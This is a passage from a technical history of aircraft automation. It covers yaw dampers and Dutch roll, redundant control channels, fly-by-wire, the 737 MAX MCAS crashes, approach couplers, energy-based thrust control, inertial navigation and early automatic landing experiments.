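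Near the ground, even a well-designed override can come too late. If the landing system on the London flight had the same 0.5 g hardover at 30 feet, and the pilot recognized it in one second and pulled back immediately, the jet would by then be about 10 feet above the runway and descending at 28 feet a second. It would hit the ground less than half a second later, at nearly twice its normal rate of descent.

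Weakening the servo would make that failure less severe, but it wouldn't help if the autopilot stopped working. At 30 feet the jet still needs to flare, and it is less than three seconds from the runway. A pilot with hands on the controls could probably finish the landing in clear air, but in thick fog the pilot can't see enough to do so and may not have enough height to climb away without touching the runway.

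Limits on force and travel reduce the damage an autopilot can do, but they don't help complete a landing after it fails. For low-visibility operations, the FAA's circular therefore suggests redundant autopilot channels, which can keep a failure from disturbing the flight path.

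## Yaw dampers and other automation that pilots came to depend on

Servo limits and override both depend on the aircraft being safe to fly with the autopilot off. Early airliners and bombers were safe to fly this way, and disconnecting the autopilot only gave their pilots more work. In the late 1940s, manufacturers began building aircraft that flew badly without automatic help, so switching that help off could make the crew's situation worse.

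### Dutch roll

The most common problem was Dutch roll. When a gust swings a jet's nose to the right, the jet keeps moving in nearly its old direction, so the air now meets it from the left. If the wings are swept back, the left wing meets the air more squarely and the right wing more obliquely, so the left wing gains lift and the jet rolls right. Meanwhile, the air pushes on the fin and swings the nose back to the left. The nose overshoots, the air comes from the right, and the sequence repeats in the opposite direction.

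Straight-winged aircraft do this too, but sweep strengthens the roll, and the thin air where jets cruise damps the motion less. Designers still wanted sweep because it delays the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound. They could enlarge the fin to reduce the motion, but that adds weight and drag, and Haus had already explained how a fin that is too powerful turns a small bank into a spiral.

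Northrop's YB-49, a jet bomber that was almost all wing, had no fuselage or tail to resist yaw, only small fins. After turns and in rough air, its nose swung from side to side, which made its bombing less accurate. Northrop used an autopilot with yaw damping to steady it. Boeing's swept-wing B-47, which also first flew in 1947, needed a yaw damper too.

Northrop's F-89D interceptor had nearly straight wings, but it fired unguided rockets, which would have scattered if its nose swung from side to side. Duane McRuer, who worked on flight control at Northrop from 1948 to 1954, developed what he called a sideslip stability augmenter. The F-89D was the first aircraft to use it, according to *Duane T. McRuer* (Bryson and Speyer, 2012). The US patent followed in 1958 (Klyde, 2007, *An All Too Brief Tribute to Duane McRuer*).

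Engineers measure how well a motion dies away by its damping ratio. At a ratio of zero, the oscillation never shrinks, and at 1 the aircraft returns to rest without overshooting. For small ratios:

time to half amplitude = 0.693 ÷ (damping ratio × natural frequency)

Suppose the Madrid jet's Dutch roll has a natural frequency of 1.2 radians per second, or one full swing every 5.2 seconds. With a damping ratio of 0.03, each swing is 83% as large as the one before, and the oscillation takes about 19 seconds to halve. By then another gust has probably started it again. If a damper raises the ratio to 0.2, each swing is only 28% as large as the one before, and the oscillation halves in about 3 seconds.

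### How pilots make it worse

A pilot could try to do the damper's job by hand, but a five-hour flight contains more than 3,000 of these swings. The timing is also difficult, because the pilot has to push hardest against the motion in the middle of each swing, when it is fastest, but most easily sees the bank angle, which is greatest at the ends. A correction for bank that arrives half a second late is still pushing after the wings have started back, so it adds to the motion. Slow servos had made early autopilots overshoot in the same way.

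Even a prompt correction with the ailerons can reduce the damping of the Dutch roll. McRuer and Johnston compared the frequency of the Dutch roll when the ailerons are left alone with the frequency of the motion that would remain if someone held the bank angle perfectly steady. If the second frequency is higher, the damping falls when either a pilot or an autopilot makes a moderate effort to level the wings with the ailerons.

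McRuer and Johnston's examples include oscillations linked to both autopilots and pilots. A Q-2 target drone whose autopilot controlled only pitch and roll weaved almost continuously while it was engaged. In the KC-135A, a tanker closely related to the 707, Dutch roll appeared in smooth air, and the pilot amplified it when he tried to correct it with the ailerons. The autopilot's rudder channel stabilized it. The F-101B fighter had a similar oscillation at high speed, which stopped when the pilot let go of the stick. Engineers had published the causes and cures by the late 1950s, yet McRuer and Johnston's list of aircraft with the problem runs to 1970–71.

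Airlines encountered Dutch roll with the Boeing 707. On 19 October 1959, a Boeing instructor was demonstrating it near Seattle, with the yaw damper off, to a captain from Braniff, which was about to take delivery of the aircraft. Braniff's crews were used to straight-winged aircraft, and there were no simulators for practice. The FTSC's *Dutch Rolls*, a talk given at a flight-test safety workshop 65 years later, says that Boeing limited the manoeuvre to 25 degrees of bank and that another Boeing pilot on board warned the instructor he was exceeding that limit.

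According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' summary of the official investigation, the instructor let the bank reach 40 to 60 degrees. The captain, on his first training flight in a 707, then applied full right aileron while the right bank was still increasing. The instructor immediately applied full left aileron, but the jet rolled well past vertical before the roll stopped, then rolled left even more violently. Three of the four engines broke off and the aircraft caught fire. Four of the eight people on board died in the crash landing.

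The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated accidents at the time, blamed the crash on structural failures during an improper recovery from a Dutch roll that exceeded the company's limits. The accident shows how little room there was for a timing error. If the full swing took about 5 seconds, the correct and incorrect moments to apply right aileron were less than 3 seconds apart. An airline pilot whose damper failed in cruise would have started from a much gentler oscillation, so the accident doesn't show that a 707 was uncontrollable without a damper.

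Boeing later gave 707s a taller fin, a small fin under the tail and a more powerful rudder system, but kept the yaw damper.

### What a yaw damper does

A yaw damper's control law starts from yaw rate, the speed at which the nose is swinging:

filtered yaw rate = yaw rate − recent average of yaw rate

rudder deflection = K × filtered yaw rate

The damper needs the filter because an aircraft also yaws in an ordinary turn. At 450 knots and 25 degrees of bank, the nose turns about 1 degree a second. Without the filter, the damper would hold the rudder against the turn throughout. The filter, which engineers call a washout, passes quick changes and lets a steady signal fade. If its time constant is 3 seconds, the signal from a steady turn falls to 37% after 3 seconds and 5% after 9. An oscillation at 1.2 radians per second still gets through at 96% of its strength. Johnston reproduced diagrams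 with washouts for several aircraft, including the B-58 bomber, while the A-4 attack aircraft's filter also removed rapid vibration.

K has to change with speed, because the rudder is more powerful in a faster airstream. In one of Johnston's diagrams, for the C-5A military transport, a gain in the yaw channel falls from 2.58 at low speed to 0.32 at high speed.

Suppose K is 0.5 and the damper can move the rudder at most 3 degrees. If the jet's nose swings 3 degrees each side, its yaw rate peaks at 3.6 degrees a second and the damper needs 1.8 degrees of rudder. If the nose swings 5 degrees each side, the damper needs the full 3 degrees. At 10 degrees each side, it needs 6 degrees but can move the rudder only 3, so it supplies about 60% of its normal damping. A small damper can therefore keep Dutch roll from building up, but it is less effective against an oscillation that is already large.

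### Failure of a damper

A yaw damper works while the pilot is flying, whereas a cruise autopilot does a job that the pilot could do instead. Most of a pilot's experience of how the aircraft handles comes from flying with the damper on. On the Pilatus PC-12, a turboprop, pressing the disconnect switch halfway turns off the autopilot but leaves the yaw damper on, according to the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

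For small aircraft like this one, AOPA advises leaving the damper off for takeoff and landing, when it could resist the pilot's rudder inputs. On the Boeing 727, damping was critical to safety, so each of the rudder's two sections had its own yaw damper. If one damper failed, the crew still had some damping from the other.

Because an airliner's yaw damper is usually in series and doesn't move the pedals, the crew may learn of a failure only from a warning light or the aircraft's motion. By then the aircraft has returned to the behaviour the damper was correcting, and the pilots may never have flown it that way.

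This happened to the crew of a US Air Force KC-135R tanker on 3 May 2013. Code7700's *case study kc 135r 63 8877* quotes the Air Force's accident report. About six minutes after takeoff, the pilot remarked that the aircraft was "kind of waffling a lot" and that the series yaw damper wasn't really working. The nose was swinging about one degree each way. Three minutes later, the oscillation had grown to 3 degrees of yaw and 5 degrees of bank each way. It kept growing as the crew tried to control the aircraft, until the tail broke off. All three crew members died. The Air Force attributed the accident to the faulty control system and the crew's rudder inputs during the Dutch roll, and it criticized their training in recognizing and recovering from one.

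In faster aircraft, losing the yaw damper could immediately make the aircraft harder to control. The XB-70, an experimental supersonic bomber, went into growing roll oscillations at high supersonic speeds with its yaw augmentation off, and McRuer and Johnston reported that pilots could not manoeuvre it in roll then. The X-15 rocket plane had a similar problem at high angles of attack when its roll and yaw dampers were off. On the B-58, a failed yaw damper could make a working roll damper or autopilot unstable, because both had been designed for an aircraft with a working yaw damper.

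### From small servos to full authority

Early dampers usually had one gyroscope, one amplifier and one servo for each axis. Designers could accept this as long as the servo could move the surface only a few degrees. The pilot could counter a hardover, and if the damper stopped working, the pilot could slow down or descend until the aircraft was easier to fly.

As aircraft became harder to fly without augmentation, they needed larger corrections, so designers had to give the servos more travel, which made a hardover more dangerous. A failed damper also became more dangerous because the aircraft needed correction all the time.

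One way to prevent hardovers was to install two channels and compare their commands. If the commands differed by more than a set amount, the system returned the servo to neutral and disconnected. Engineers called this "fail soft" because the aircraft lost the damping but avoided a hardover.

With only two channels, the comparator can't identify which one is wrong, so it disconnects both. If each channel fails once in 1,000 hours on average, the pair disconnects about once every 500 hours. The crew therefore loses the damper twice as often as with a single channel, but the loss is gentle.

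Healthy channels can also give different commands, because no two gyroscopes and amplifiers match exactly. Suppose the second channel's gain is 10% higher than the first's, and the comparator trips at a difference of half a degree. When the first channel commands 2 degrees of rudder, their commands differ by 0.2 degrees and the system stays on. In turbulence, when the pilot most needs the damper, the first channel might command 6 degrees. The commands then differ by 0.6 degrees, and the system shuts itself down. Raising the threshold to 1 degree prevents this false alarm, but it also lets a real fault push the rudder further before the comparator acts.

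With three channels, a system can outvote a faulty one and keep working. McRuer and Johnston recorded a plan to retrofit the B-58 with triple-redundant yaw dampers after its damper failures. The F-111, whose handling changed greatly as its wings swept, had a triple-redundant yaw damper that could keep working after one channel failed.

The B-52 bomber's original yaw damper took its signal from a single rate gyroscope. The US Air Force later retrofitted nearly 300 aircraft with a new augmentation system, which improved damping in pitch as well as yaw and reduced structural bending. According to *B-52 stability augmentation system reliability*, the modification made the rudder and elevators completely dependent on hydraulic power. The system accumulated more than 300,000 flight hours, and its reliability in service was comparable to its reliability in tests. This is stronger evidence than most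 earlier augmentation systems had, because it compares a prediction with a long record of use.

Designers also used the trim system to extend what a small servo could do. A series servo with 3 degrees of travel has no travel left to counter gusts if it must hold a steady 3-degree correction. In several arrangements that McRuer and Johnston described, a slow trim motor takes over the steady correction and lets the fast servo return towards the middle. This keeps a sudden hardover small, but given enough time, the trim motor can move the surface much further than the fast servo can.

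Automation in the F-16 fighter, which first flew in 1974, did more than add small corrections to the pilot's inputs. General Dynamics designed the aircraft to be unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds, which reduced drag and helped it turn. When a gust raises the nose of an unstable aircraft, the air pushes the nose up further, so computers had to correct the F-16's pitch continually and faster than a pilot could. The aircraft had four electronic channels and no mechanical linkage from the stick to the control surfaces. The stick sent electrical signals to the computers, which moved the surfaces and limited how sharply the pilot could pull up. Some airliners later adopted similar limits.

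This arrangement is called fly-by-wire, and in the F-16 the augmentation had full authority. The pilot couldn't overpower it, because no mechanical linkage connected the stick to the control surfaces, and couldn't keep flying with it disconnected. A poorly chosen gain could now be as serious as a broken part. During a fast taxi test on 20 January 1974, the prototype's roll control was too sensitive, and the aircraft rocked so badly that it scraped the runway. Test pilot Phil Oestricher took off to avoid worse damage and landed six minutes later.

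### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The F-16's designers knew from the start that its system would have full authority, but an augmentor on the Boeing 737 MAX gained authority late in development. Boeing added this augmentor, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher. At high angles of attack, when the wing meets the air steeply, the engine housings added lift that tended to raise the nose. This made the control column feel too light as the aircraft approached a stall. MCAS countered the effect by moving the horizontal stabilizer to lower the nose. It operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.

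Boeing first intended MCAS for hard manoeuvres at high speed. The system could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the load factor, the "g" felt on board, were high. In 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS near a stall at low speed. The stabilizer has less effect in a slower airstream, so Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. It also dropped the load-factor condition, because a slow approach to a stall doesn't produce high g.

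The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so one faulty sensor could set it off. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. If the pilot used the trim switches to raise the nose and the sensor still read high, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the trim motor from lowering the nose. Boeing disabled that cutout while MCAS was operating, so pilots who pulled back were in much the same position as the crew at Nagoya.

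A false reading from one sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The inquiries found that the assumption about reaction time was as important as the stabilizer limit. Boeing had relied on FAA guidance that allows pilots four seconds to recognize a problem and react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic.

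Boeing's later simulator tests didn't reproduce the whole failure either. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted stabilizer movement, but not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the accident flights, the same fault also triggered a false stall warning, which shook the captain's control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to recognize the stabilizer's movement amid these warnings.

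Boeing judged that extending MCAS to low speeds did not make its failure more hazardous. Few people outside the company knew enough to question that. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers hadn't known about the increase in authority, although some of the agency's flight-test staff had. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents it submitted.

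In November 2020, the FAA ordered changes before the aircraft could return to service. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the control column alone.

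## From holding attitude to flying the route and managing energy

While some engineers developed dampers, others extended the autopilot from controlling the aircraft's attitude to controlling its height, its track over the ground and eventually its whole route. They did this mostly by adding outer loops to an inner loop that already worked.

### How a height error moves the elevator

Suppose the jet from Madrid is cruising at 450 knots and a downdraught leaves it 100 feet below its selected height. Two equations bring it back:

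commanded pitch = level-flight pitch + A × (selected height − measured height)

elevator deflection = B × (commanded pitch − measured pitch) − C × rate of pitch

If A is one hundredth of a degree per foot, the height equation commands 1 degree of extra pitch, and the autopilot uses the elevator equation to raise the nose by that much. Once the jet's flight path has also risen by 1 degree, the jet climbs at about 13 feet a second. The extra pitch commanded shrinks with the height error, so the jet levels off as it reaches the selected height.

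The path lags behind the command, because the elevator has to rotate the jet before the wings can bend its path upwards. If A is too large, the jet overshoots, as early autopilots did when their gearing was too high for a slow servo. Watts and Setzer (1950), in *Some Recent Developments in Radio-Controlled Flight and Landing*, a report for the US Civil Aeronautics Administration, worked out the limit for an autopilot following a radio descent path. The same algebra applies to holding a height. To avoid overshooting:

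speed × A must not exceed 1 ÷ (4 × lag)

With A converted to radians per foot, the left side is about 0.13 per second, which gives the height loop a time constant of 7.5 seconds. The time constant must be at least four times the lag, so a lag of 1.5 seconds is acceptable. If the designer made A five times larger, the jet would climb about 16 feet past its target height before descending. Further lags in the servo and the altimeter would make the overshoot worse and could turn it into a growing oscillation. The outer loop has to be slow enough for the inner loop to carry out most of each command before the command changes much.

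In Johnston's diagrams of the C-5A transport, separate modes for holding height, following a descent beam, holding airspeed and following terrain all send commands to one set of pitch loops. Designers could limit the commands from an outer loop. The C-5A's localizer mode could command up to 25 degrees of bank while tracking the localizer beam, but only 7.5 degrees after the aircraft had captured the descent path.

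### Height, heading and radio beams

The pitch angle that keeps an aircraft at a constant altitude changes as it burns fuel or changes speed. With an autopilot that held only attitude, the pilot had to watch the altimeter and keep adjusting the pitch. Altitude hold used a pressure sensor to make those corrections automatically, but the pilot still chose the altitude.

Heading hold had taken over steering in the same way. Time described how the pilot of the Sperry-equipped airliner set a compass direction, engaged a clutch and turned to his weather maps and radio reports. The airline was embarrassed when word got out, because it hadn't yet applied to the US Department of Commerce for permission to use the device. It held a public flight, which it described as preliminary to official flights for the department's inspectors.

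An aircraft can hold the correct heading and still drift off its intended track. A 20-knot crosswind carries it 20 nautical miles to one side in an hour. In *"Brains for George," Flight Path Control Flies North Star on Blind Approach*, a magazine article of February 1949, Keith explained that the PB-10 autopilot sensed rotation about the aircraft's centre of gravity but not movement of the centre of gravity. To correct drift, the autopilot needed a signal that depended on position, which a radio beam could supply.

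The first couplers, which connected a radio receiver to an autopilot, combined the aircraft's distance from the beam with its heading from a directional gyro. In a crosswind an aircraft has to point slightly upwind to stay on the beam, but these couplers treated that angle as a heading error, so the aircraft settled to one side, where the two signals cancelled. Engineers fixed this either by adding an integrator, which slowly adds up the remaining error until the correction is large enough to remove it, or by using the rate at which the aircraft was approaching the beam instead of its heading. The pilot still chose the beam, but no longer had to work out how far to turn into the wind.

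A coupler tuned for a landing beam needed different settings to follow a route beacon. Watts and Setzer calculated that at 50 miles from an omnirange, a beacon that marks courses in every direction, each foot of error produced about a twenty-fifth of the signal it produced 10 miles from a landing localizer. To damp the motion properly, the constant that set the strength of the rate signal had to increase from 24 seconds to 120.

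### The approach coupler

Trans-Canada Air Lines was the first airline to receive the Pioneer Flight Path Control, a coupler that followed both ILS beams. Keith described how a crew used it. The pilot flew towards the localizer at an angle, turned a switch as the needle began to move, and watched the aircraft bank onto the beam. When the descent beam's needle approached the centre, he turned the switch again, and the coupler began to control the elevator and throttles. Near the runway he pressed a button on the control wheel and landed by hand.

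The coupler took over control of how much the aircraft turned, climbed or descended, but the pilot decided when each stage began. If he turned the switch too early, while the aircraft was still well below the descent beam, the coupler would make it climb. The designers limited the pitch the coupler could command in case this happened.

The airline had made about 40 automatic approaches by then and expected to use the system in bad weather that autumn. Watts and Setzer warned that a few test approaches were a poor way to judge a coupler, because even one that worked badly could look excellent in smooth air with a steady wind. They proposed replacing the radio signal with an artificial one that swung slowly or quickly from side to side and measuring how the aircraft responded.

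Many couplers also had a known weakness on the descent beam. They made pitch depend on the aircraft's distance from the beam, so a change of power or flap setting could leave the aircraft steadily high or low. A modified coupler, tested for several months on a DC-3-type aircraft, made the rate of change of pitch depend on that distance. When one or two people walked from the back of the cabin to the cockpit, the aircraft briefly left the beam and then settled back onto it.

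The beam's narrowing was harder to deal with, because it had the same effect as increasing A in the height equation. At about 3,800 feet from the transmitter, a typical older coupler with a one-second lag would start to overshoot unless it weakened the signal as the aircraft approached. Watts and Setzer expected couplers to work down to 50 or 75 feet, where the pilot would take over by eye. They thought fully automatic landing was still a long way from practical use.

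### Newfoundland to Brize Norton, September 1947

Three years earlier, however, a US Air Force C-54, a four-engined transport, had crossed the Atlantic and landed automatically. Before that crossing, on 1 September 1947, it had flown about 2,900 miles from Ohio to Maine, Florida and back to Ohio, and landed automatically. This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947* reprints an Air Force magazine's account of the equipment by Captain John Herbert.

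The crew taxied the C-54 onto the runway at Stephenville, Newfoundland, on 21 September and started the automatic sequence. A program on punched cards selected the radio stations, course, speed, flap setting and landing gear position, and finally applied the wheel brakes. According to *Navigation in Automatic Flight* (1948), the aircraft took off at 22:15 GMT.

The C-54's equipment raised the landing gear at 50 feet and the flaps at 1,000 feet, and adjusted the engines for the climb. Over the ocean, it held a preset compass heading while a counter measured the distance flown through the air, then switched to the next stage when the count ended. This method, dead reckoning, doesn't correct for an unexpected wind, so the plane also carried a radio compass, which could switch between preselected frequencies and steer towards a transmitter. Ships along the route provided signals.

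On reaching its last radio station, the C-54 reduced power, lowered its wheels and flaps, and circled down at 500 feet a minute to 2,000 feet. It then joined the descent beam and followed it to the runway at Brize Norton in England. The flight covered 2,400 miles in 12 hours and 5 minutes. *Robot Plane Flies Ocean*, a newsreel script, claims only that the pilots never touched the controls after takeoff, but *Navigation in Automatic Flight* states that the takeoff was automatic too and that nobody interfered during the flight.

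Fourteen people were aboard, including two pilots, two navigators and British observers. Time's *Science* pages described the day at Brize Norton as unusually fine. Captain Thomas Wells, who flew as copilot, admitted that some of the C-54's automatic touchdowns could have been called hard landings. He said the Air Force had chosen the C-54 because its landing gear could withstand them, and he compared the equipment to a Ford Model T. On 7 October the aircraft left England to repeat the crossing westwards, again with good weather forecast, according to *Pilotless Return Flight Across Atlantic*.

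The crossing showed that equipment of 1947 could perform every stage of a planned flight. Like Lawrence Sperry's passes in 1914, it was little evidence of reliability, since a system that crashed on one crossing in fifty would still complete a single crossing 98% of the time. It also gave no airline permission to do the same. Eighteen years after the C-54's flight, *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (1965) described equipment that the FAA had certified for automatic landings in low visibility during regular airline service. The Trident made its first automatic touchdown with passengers that same year and received Category IIIa certification seven years later.

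### Thrust, height and speed

A coupler that steers only with the elevator can follow a path, but the aircraft speeds up or slows down as it does so. For moderate climbs and descents:

(thrust − drag) ÷ weight = climb angle in radians + acceleration ÷ g

At constant speed the last term is zero. Three degrees is 0.052 radians, so a 3-degree climb needs thrust to exceed drag by about 5% of the aircraft's weight, or about 6,800 pounds for a jet weighing 130,000 pounds. If the pilot raises the nose for the same climb without adding thrust, the jet loses about 1 knot per second.

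In 1950 engineers still disagreed about whether and how to automate the throttles. Watts and Setzer reported that some wanted an automatic throttle to hold airspeed or angle of attack, some wanted it to respond to the descent beam, and others thought it a useless frill. Aircraft were flying with equipment based on each view. On later airliners, the autopilot commonly controlled the path with the elevator, while an autothrottle adjusted engine power to hold the speed the crew had chosen.

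Lambregts, a Boeing engineer, argued in *Functional Integration of Vertical Flight Path and Speed Control Using Energy Principles* (1983) that this division was a mistake. Lambregts wrote that designers usually built the autopilot first and gained good control of the path by giving up some control of speed. The autothrottle then had to either let the speed wander or move the throttles more than pilots would accept.

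Suppose the jet is flying at 240 knots when the crew wants 250, and is about 217 feet too high. Its total energy is correct, because descending 217 feet would give it the missing 10 knots. A separate autothrottle responds only to the low speed and adds thrust. Meanwhile, the autopilot lowers the nose to descend, which also increases the speed. The autothrottle then has to remove the thrust it added.

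Lambregts's total energy control system shared both errors between the two controls:

thrust command depends on: path-angle error + (acceleration error ÷ g)

elevator command depends on: (acceleration error ÷ g) − path-angle error

Thrust changes the total energy, while the elevator exchanges height for speed. For the jet that is high and slow, the two errors in the thrust equation have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the throttles stay almost still. In the elevator equation the errors add together, so the elevator lowers the nose. When Lambregts simulated a Boeing 737 descending and accelerating at the same time, the throttles barely moved.

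With a conventional autopilot, a crew could select a climb that the engines couldn't sustain, and the autopilot would keep the nose up while the speed fell. Lambregts wrote that numerous incidents of this kind had ended in a stall or in excessive speed. If a climb or descent took his system to a thrust limit, it held the speed with the elevator and gave up the selected path. The crew had therefore also handed the system the choice of which instruction to drop when the aircraft couldn't follow both.

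In his simulation of a severe wind shear, a Boeing 747 lost 5 knots of airspeed every second. The system advanced the throttles to their limit, abandoned the selected height of 5,000 feet and descended at a safe minimum speed. When he changed the filtering to halve throttle movement in turbulence, the throttles responded more slowly in the same simulated shear and the aircraft came very close to a stall. NASA later flew the system on its own 737. Engineers are still working on the choice between path and speed. Kapelius, Kienitz and Verhalen (2026) compared two total energy designs for a twin-engined airliner that has run out of thrust.

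### Inertial navigation and the flight management computer

Radio beams guide an aircraft only within range of a transmitter, and there were few transmitters across the oceans. Inertial navigation, which airliners adopted around 1970, doesn't need them. Gyroscopes track the aircraft's orientation while accelerometers measure its acceleration. A computer adds up the acceleration to get velocity, then adds up the velocity to get the distance travelled from a known starting point. Unlike the C-54's counter, the system accounts for wind. Small sensor errors also add up, and airline systems typically drifted about a mile per hour of flight.

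Crews typed in the starting position and the latitude and longitude of a series of waypoints, and the autopilot flew from one to the next. The equipment now calculated the aircraft's position, which had been the navigator's job, and airlines stopped carrying navigators on long flights.

The flight management computers of the 1980s, on aircraft such as the Boeing 767, stored the waypoints and a model of the aircraft's performance. The crew entered a route and a number for how much the airline valued time against fuel, and the computer calculated the speeds and where to begin the descent. From 35,000 feet, a 3-degree descent to sea level has to begin about 110 nautical miles out. Crews had previously made this calculation themselves, allowing for wind and air traffic control. They still approved the route and could change it at any time.

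By 1983 the autopilot, the autothrottle and the new navigation computer could all control path and speed. Lambregts considered this overlap wasteful and confusing for pilots. He wanted the navigation computer only to calculate targets and send them to the flight control computer, which would do all the steering.

### Flying accurately to the wrong place

When an early autopilot made a mistake, the pilot could see it within seconds by looking at the horizon. A wrong waypoint is harder to notice, because the aircraft may fly smoothly towards it for hours while the instruments show it exactly on track.

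Air New Zealand flight 901, a sightseeing trip to Antarctica on 28 November 1979, used inertial navigation. At a briefing nineteen days earlier, the pilots had seen a flight plan that led down McMurdo Sound, a wide stretch of flat sea ice. An old typing error in the longitude of the last waypoint had put the route there. Hours before the flight, the airline's navigation staff moved the waypoint by 2 degrees and 10 minutes of longitude, about 27 nautical miles at that latitude, without telling the crew. The new route led straight toward Mount Erebus, a 12,448-foot volcano.

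The crew entered the new coordinates. Near the end of the route, the captain believed that the sound lay ahead. He descended to about 1,500 feet in clear air beneath the cloud and set the autopilot to follow the inertial track again. Under the overcast, the snow on the volcano's slope looked just like flat ice. The DC-10 hit the slope, killing all 257 people aboard.

New Zealand's chief inspector of air accidents blamed the decision to continue at low level when the crew was unsure of its position. A royal commission led by the judge Peter Mahon instead blamed the airline for changing the waypoint without telling the crew. Comparing the aircraft's inertial units would not have revealed the error, because they all used the same coordinates. A map could have revealed it, and Mahon found that the captain had plotted the route with the old waypoint on a map the evening before the flight.

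## Experimental automatic landings, 1937 to 1961

By 1950 a coupler could take an airliner down the descent beam to about 50 feet, where the pilot took over and landed by eye. In thick fog the pilot couldn't see well enough to do that. Engineers had been trying to automate the last 50 feet since the 1930s, and they first succeeded with slow aircraft that could fly straight onto the runway without levelling off.

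### Landing without a flare

Captains Carl Crane and George Holloman of the US Army Air Corps and the engineer Raymond Stout made two automatic landings within an hour near Dayton, Ohio, on 23 August 1937. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *First Automatic Airplane Landing*, the project had little money, and its staff adapted old equipment from other projects and paid for some of the materials themselves.

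The captains described their method in Radio-Craft's *Short-Wave Radio Lands Army Plane Without Human Aid!* (1937). Four radio trucks stood in a line leading to the runway. Each carried a transmitter that the aircraft's radio compass could point to, and a marker beacon that the aircraft detected only when it flew nearly overhead. The pilot flew to a set height within about 20 miles of the field and closed a master switch. A Sperry autopilot then held that height and turned the aircraft towards the truck farthest from the runway. As the aircraft passed over each marker, a selector retuned the radio compass to the next truck.

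On the way to the last truck, a motor on the throttle reduced power to let the aircraft down to a minimum height. After that truck, the motor set a steady descent that continued until the wheels touched, and the captains described no flare. A switch on the landing gear then idled the engine and applied the brakes. The team later repeated the landings with outside observers aboard, in crosswinds of up to 11 miles an hour.

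Early in 1945, a Boeing 247D landed itself, also without a flare, at Defford, an English airfield used for radar research. *The development of Automatic Landing* (Easson, 2011) says it reportedly landed in complete darkness, guided by SCS 51, the American radio beam system from which ILS developed. *From Secret Airfield to Museum*, by Worcester People and Places, instead credits two British radar aids, Rebecca and BABS. The confusion may have arisen because engineers at Defford also tested a radar-based landing system.

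Without a flare, an aircraft hits the runway at its full rate of descent. Watts and Setzer calculated that an aircraft flying down a 2.5-degree path at 120 miles an hour descends at 460 feet a minute, or nearly 8 feet a second. They called the jolt tolerable but rather stiff. The energy that the landing gear must absorb grows with the square of the rate of descent, so it is nearly two and a half times as great for the jet approaching Heathrow at 12 feet a second, and a gust could add more. Faster aircraft therefore needed a flare, and to perform one, an automatic system had to measure the aircraft's height to within a few feet.

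### Why the British chose automation

Britain set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) in 1945 and 1946 at two airfields in Suffolk. The unit belonged to the Royal Aircraft Establishment and worked on landing aids for the air force, the navy and the airlines.

Taylor (1948), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, explained why BLEU had decided to automate the landing. An online copy of the article is dated both October 1945 and April 1948, but only the later date can be right because, according to the TRE Journal's *Editorial* for the same issue, the journal began in July 1944 and its editor of four years had left. The October 1945 issue, introduced by the TRE Journal's *Editorial* (1945), was mostly about a bombing aid called Oboe and contained nothing by Taylor.

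Taylor wrote that a skilful pilot using SCS 51 on a good site could get down to 200 or 250 feet, about 1,200 yards from touchdown, but then had to see the ground. People had often suggested giving the pilot an artificial picture of the runway, but Taylor doubted that radio could produce one with enough detail. A sharp picture requires either a short wavelength or a very large aerial, and short wavelengths don't penetrate all weather. For example, a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength and a 1-metre aerial blurs together objects less than about 1.7 degrees apart. At 1,200 yards, that angle spans more than 100 feet, most of the width of a typical runway.

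Without a picture, the pilot had to work from gyroscopic instruments and radio signals, which Taylor called "an extremely artificial set of data". The pilot combined these signals and moved the controls accordingly, so it was logical to have electrical equipment do it. Haus had made nearly the same argument about instrument flying in 1936. But a pilot can change how strongly to respond to a signal, or ignore it, as the occasion demands, and Taylor wrote that whether a "black box" with fixed laws could replace the pilot "remains to be seen".

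### Keeping the wings level at low speed

BLEU began with the C-1, the wartime bomber autopilot. Its gearing of about one was too low for accurate flying at landing speeds, when the control surfaces have less effect and must move further to correct the same error.

Its replacement, the Smith's Mark IX, allowed higher gearing. It used a different control law:

rate of control movement = gearing × rate of deviation

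Adding up both sides over time gives the displacement law that the C-1 used, but only if the equipment adds without error. An error of a twentieth of a degree per second during a two-minute turn would bring the aircraft out of the turn with one wing 6 degrees low, and the autopilot would treat that as level. Pendulums could correct this error in straight flight but not in a turn, so it could build up in an aircraft that had been circling for some time while waiting to land in fog.

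Taylor wrote that the engineers worked around this by adjusting the autopilot to turn without sideslip at approach speed as long as its level reference was correct. Any sideslip then almost certainly meant that the reference was wrong. A pendulum that normally corrected the rudder could detect the sideslip, so they switched its signal to the ailerons for the approach.

### A hundred approaches

Taylor reported the errors from a hundred recorded approaches along the SCS 51 beam at Woodbridge. On average, the aircraft was 21 yards from the runway centreline and 15 yards from the centre of the beam. He also gave the probable error, the distance that half of the errors fall within, and separated it into its two sources.

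| Source of error | Probable error |
|---|---|
| Beam not exactly on the centreline | 11 yards |
| Aircraft not exactly on the beam | 12 yards |
| Both together | 16 yards |

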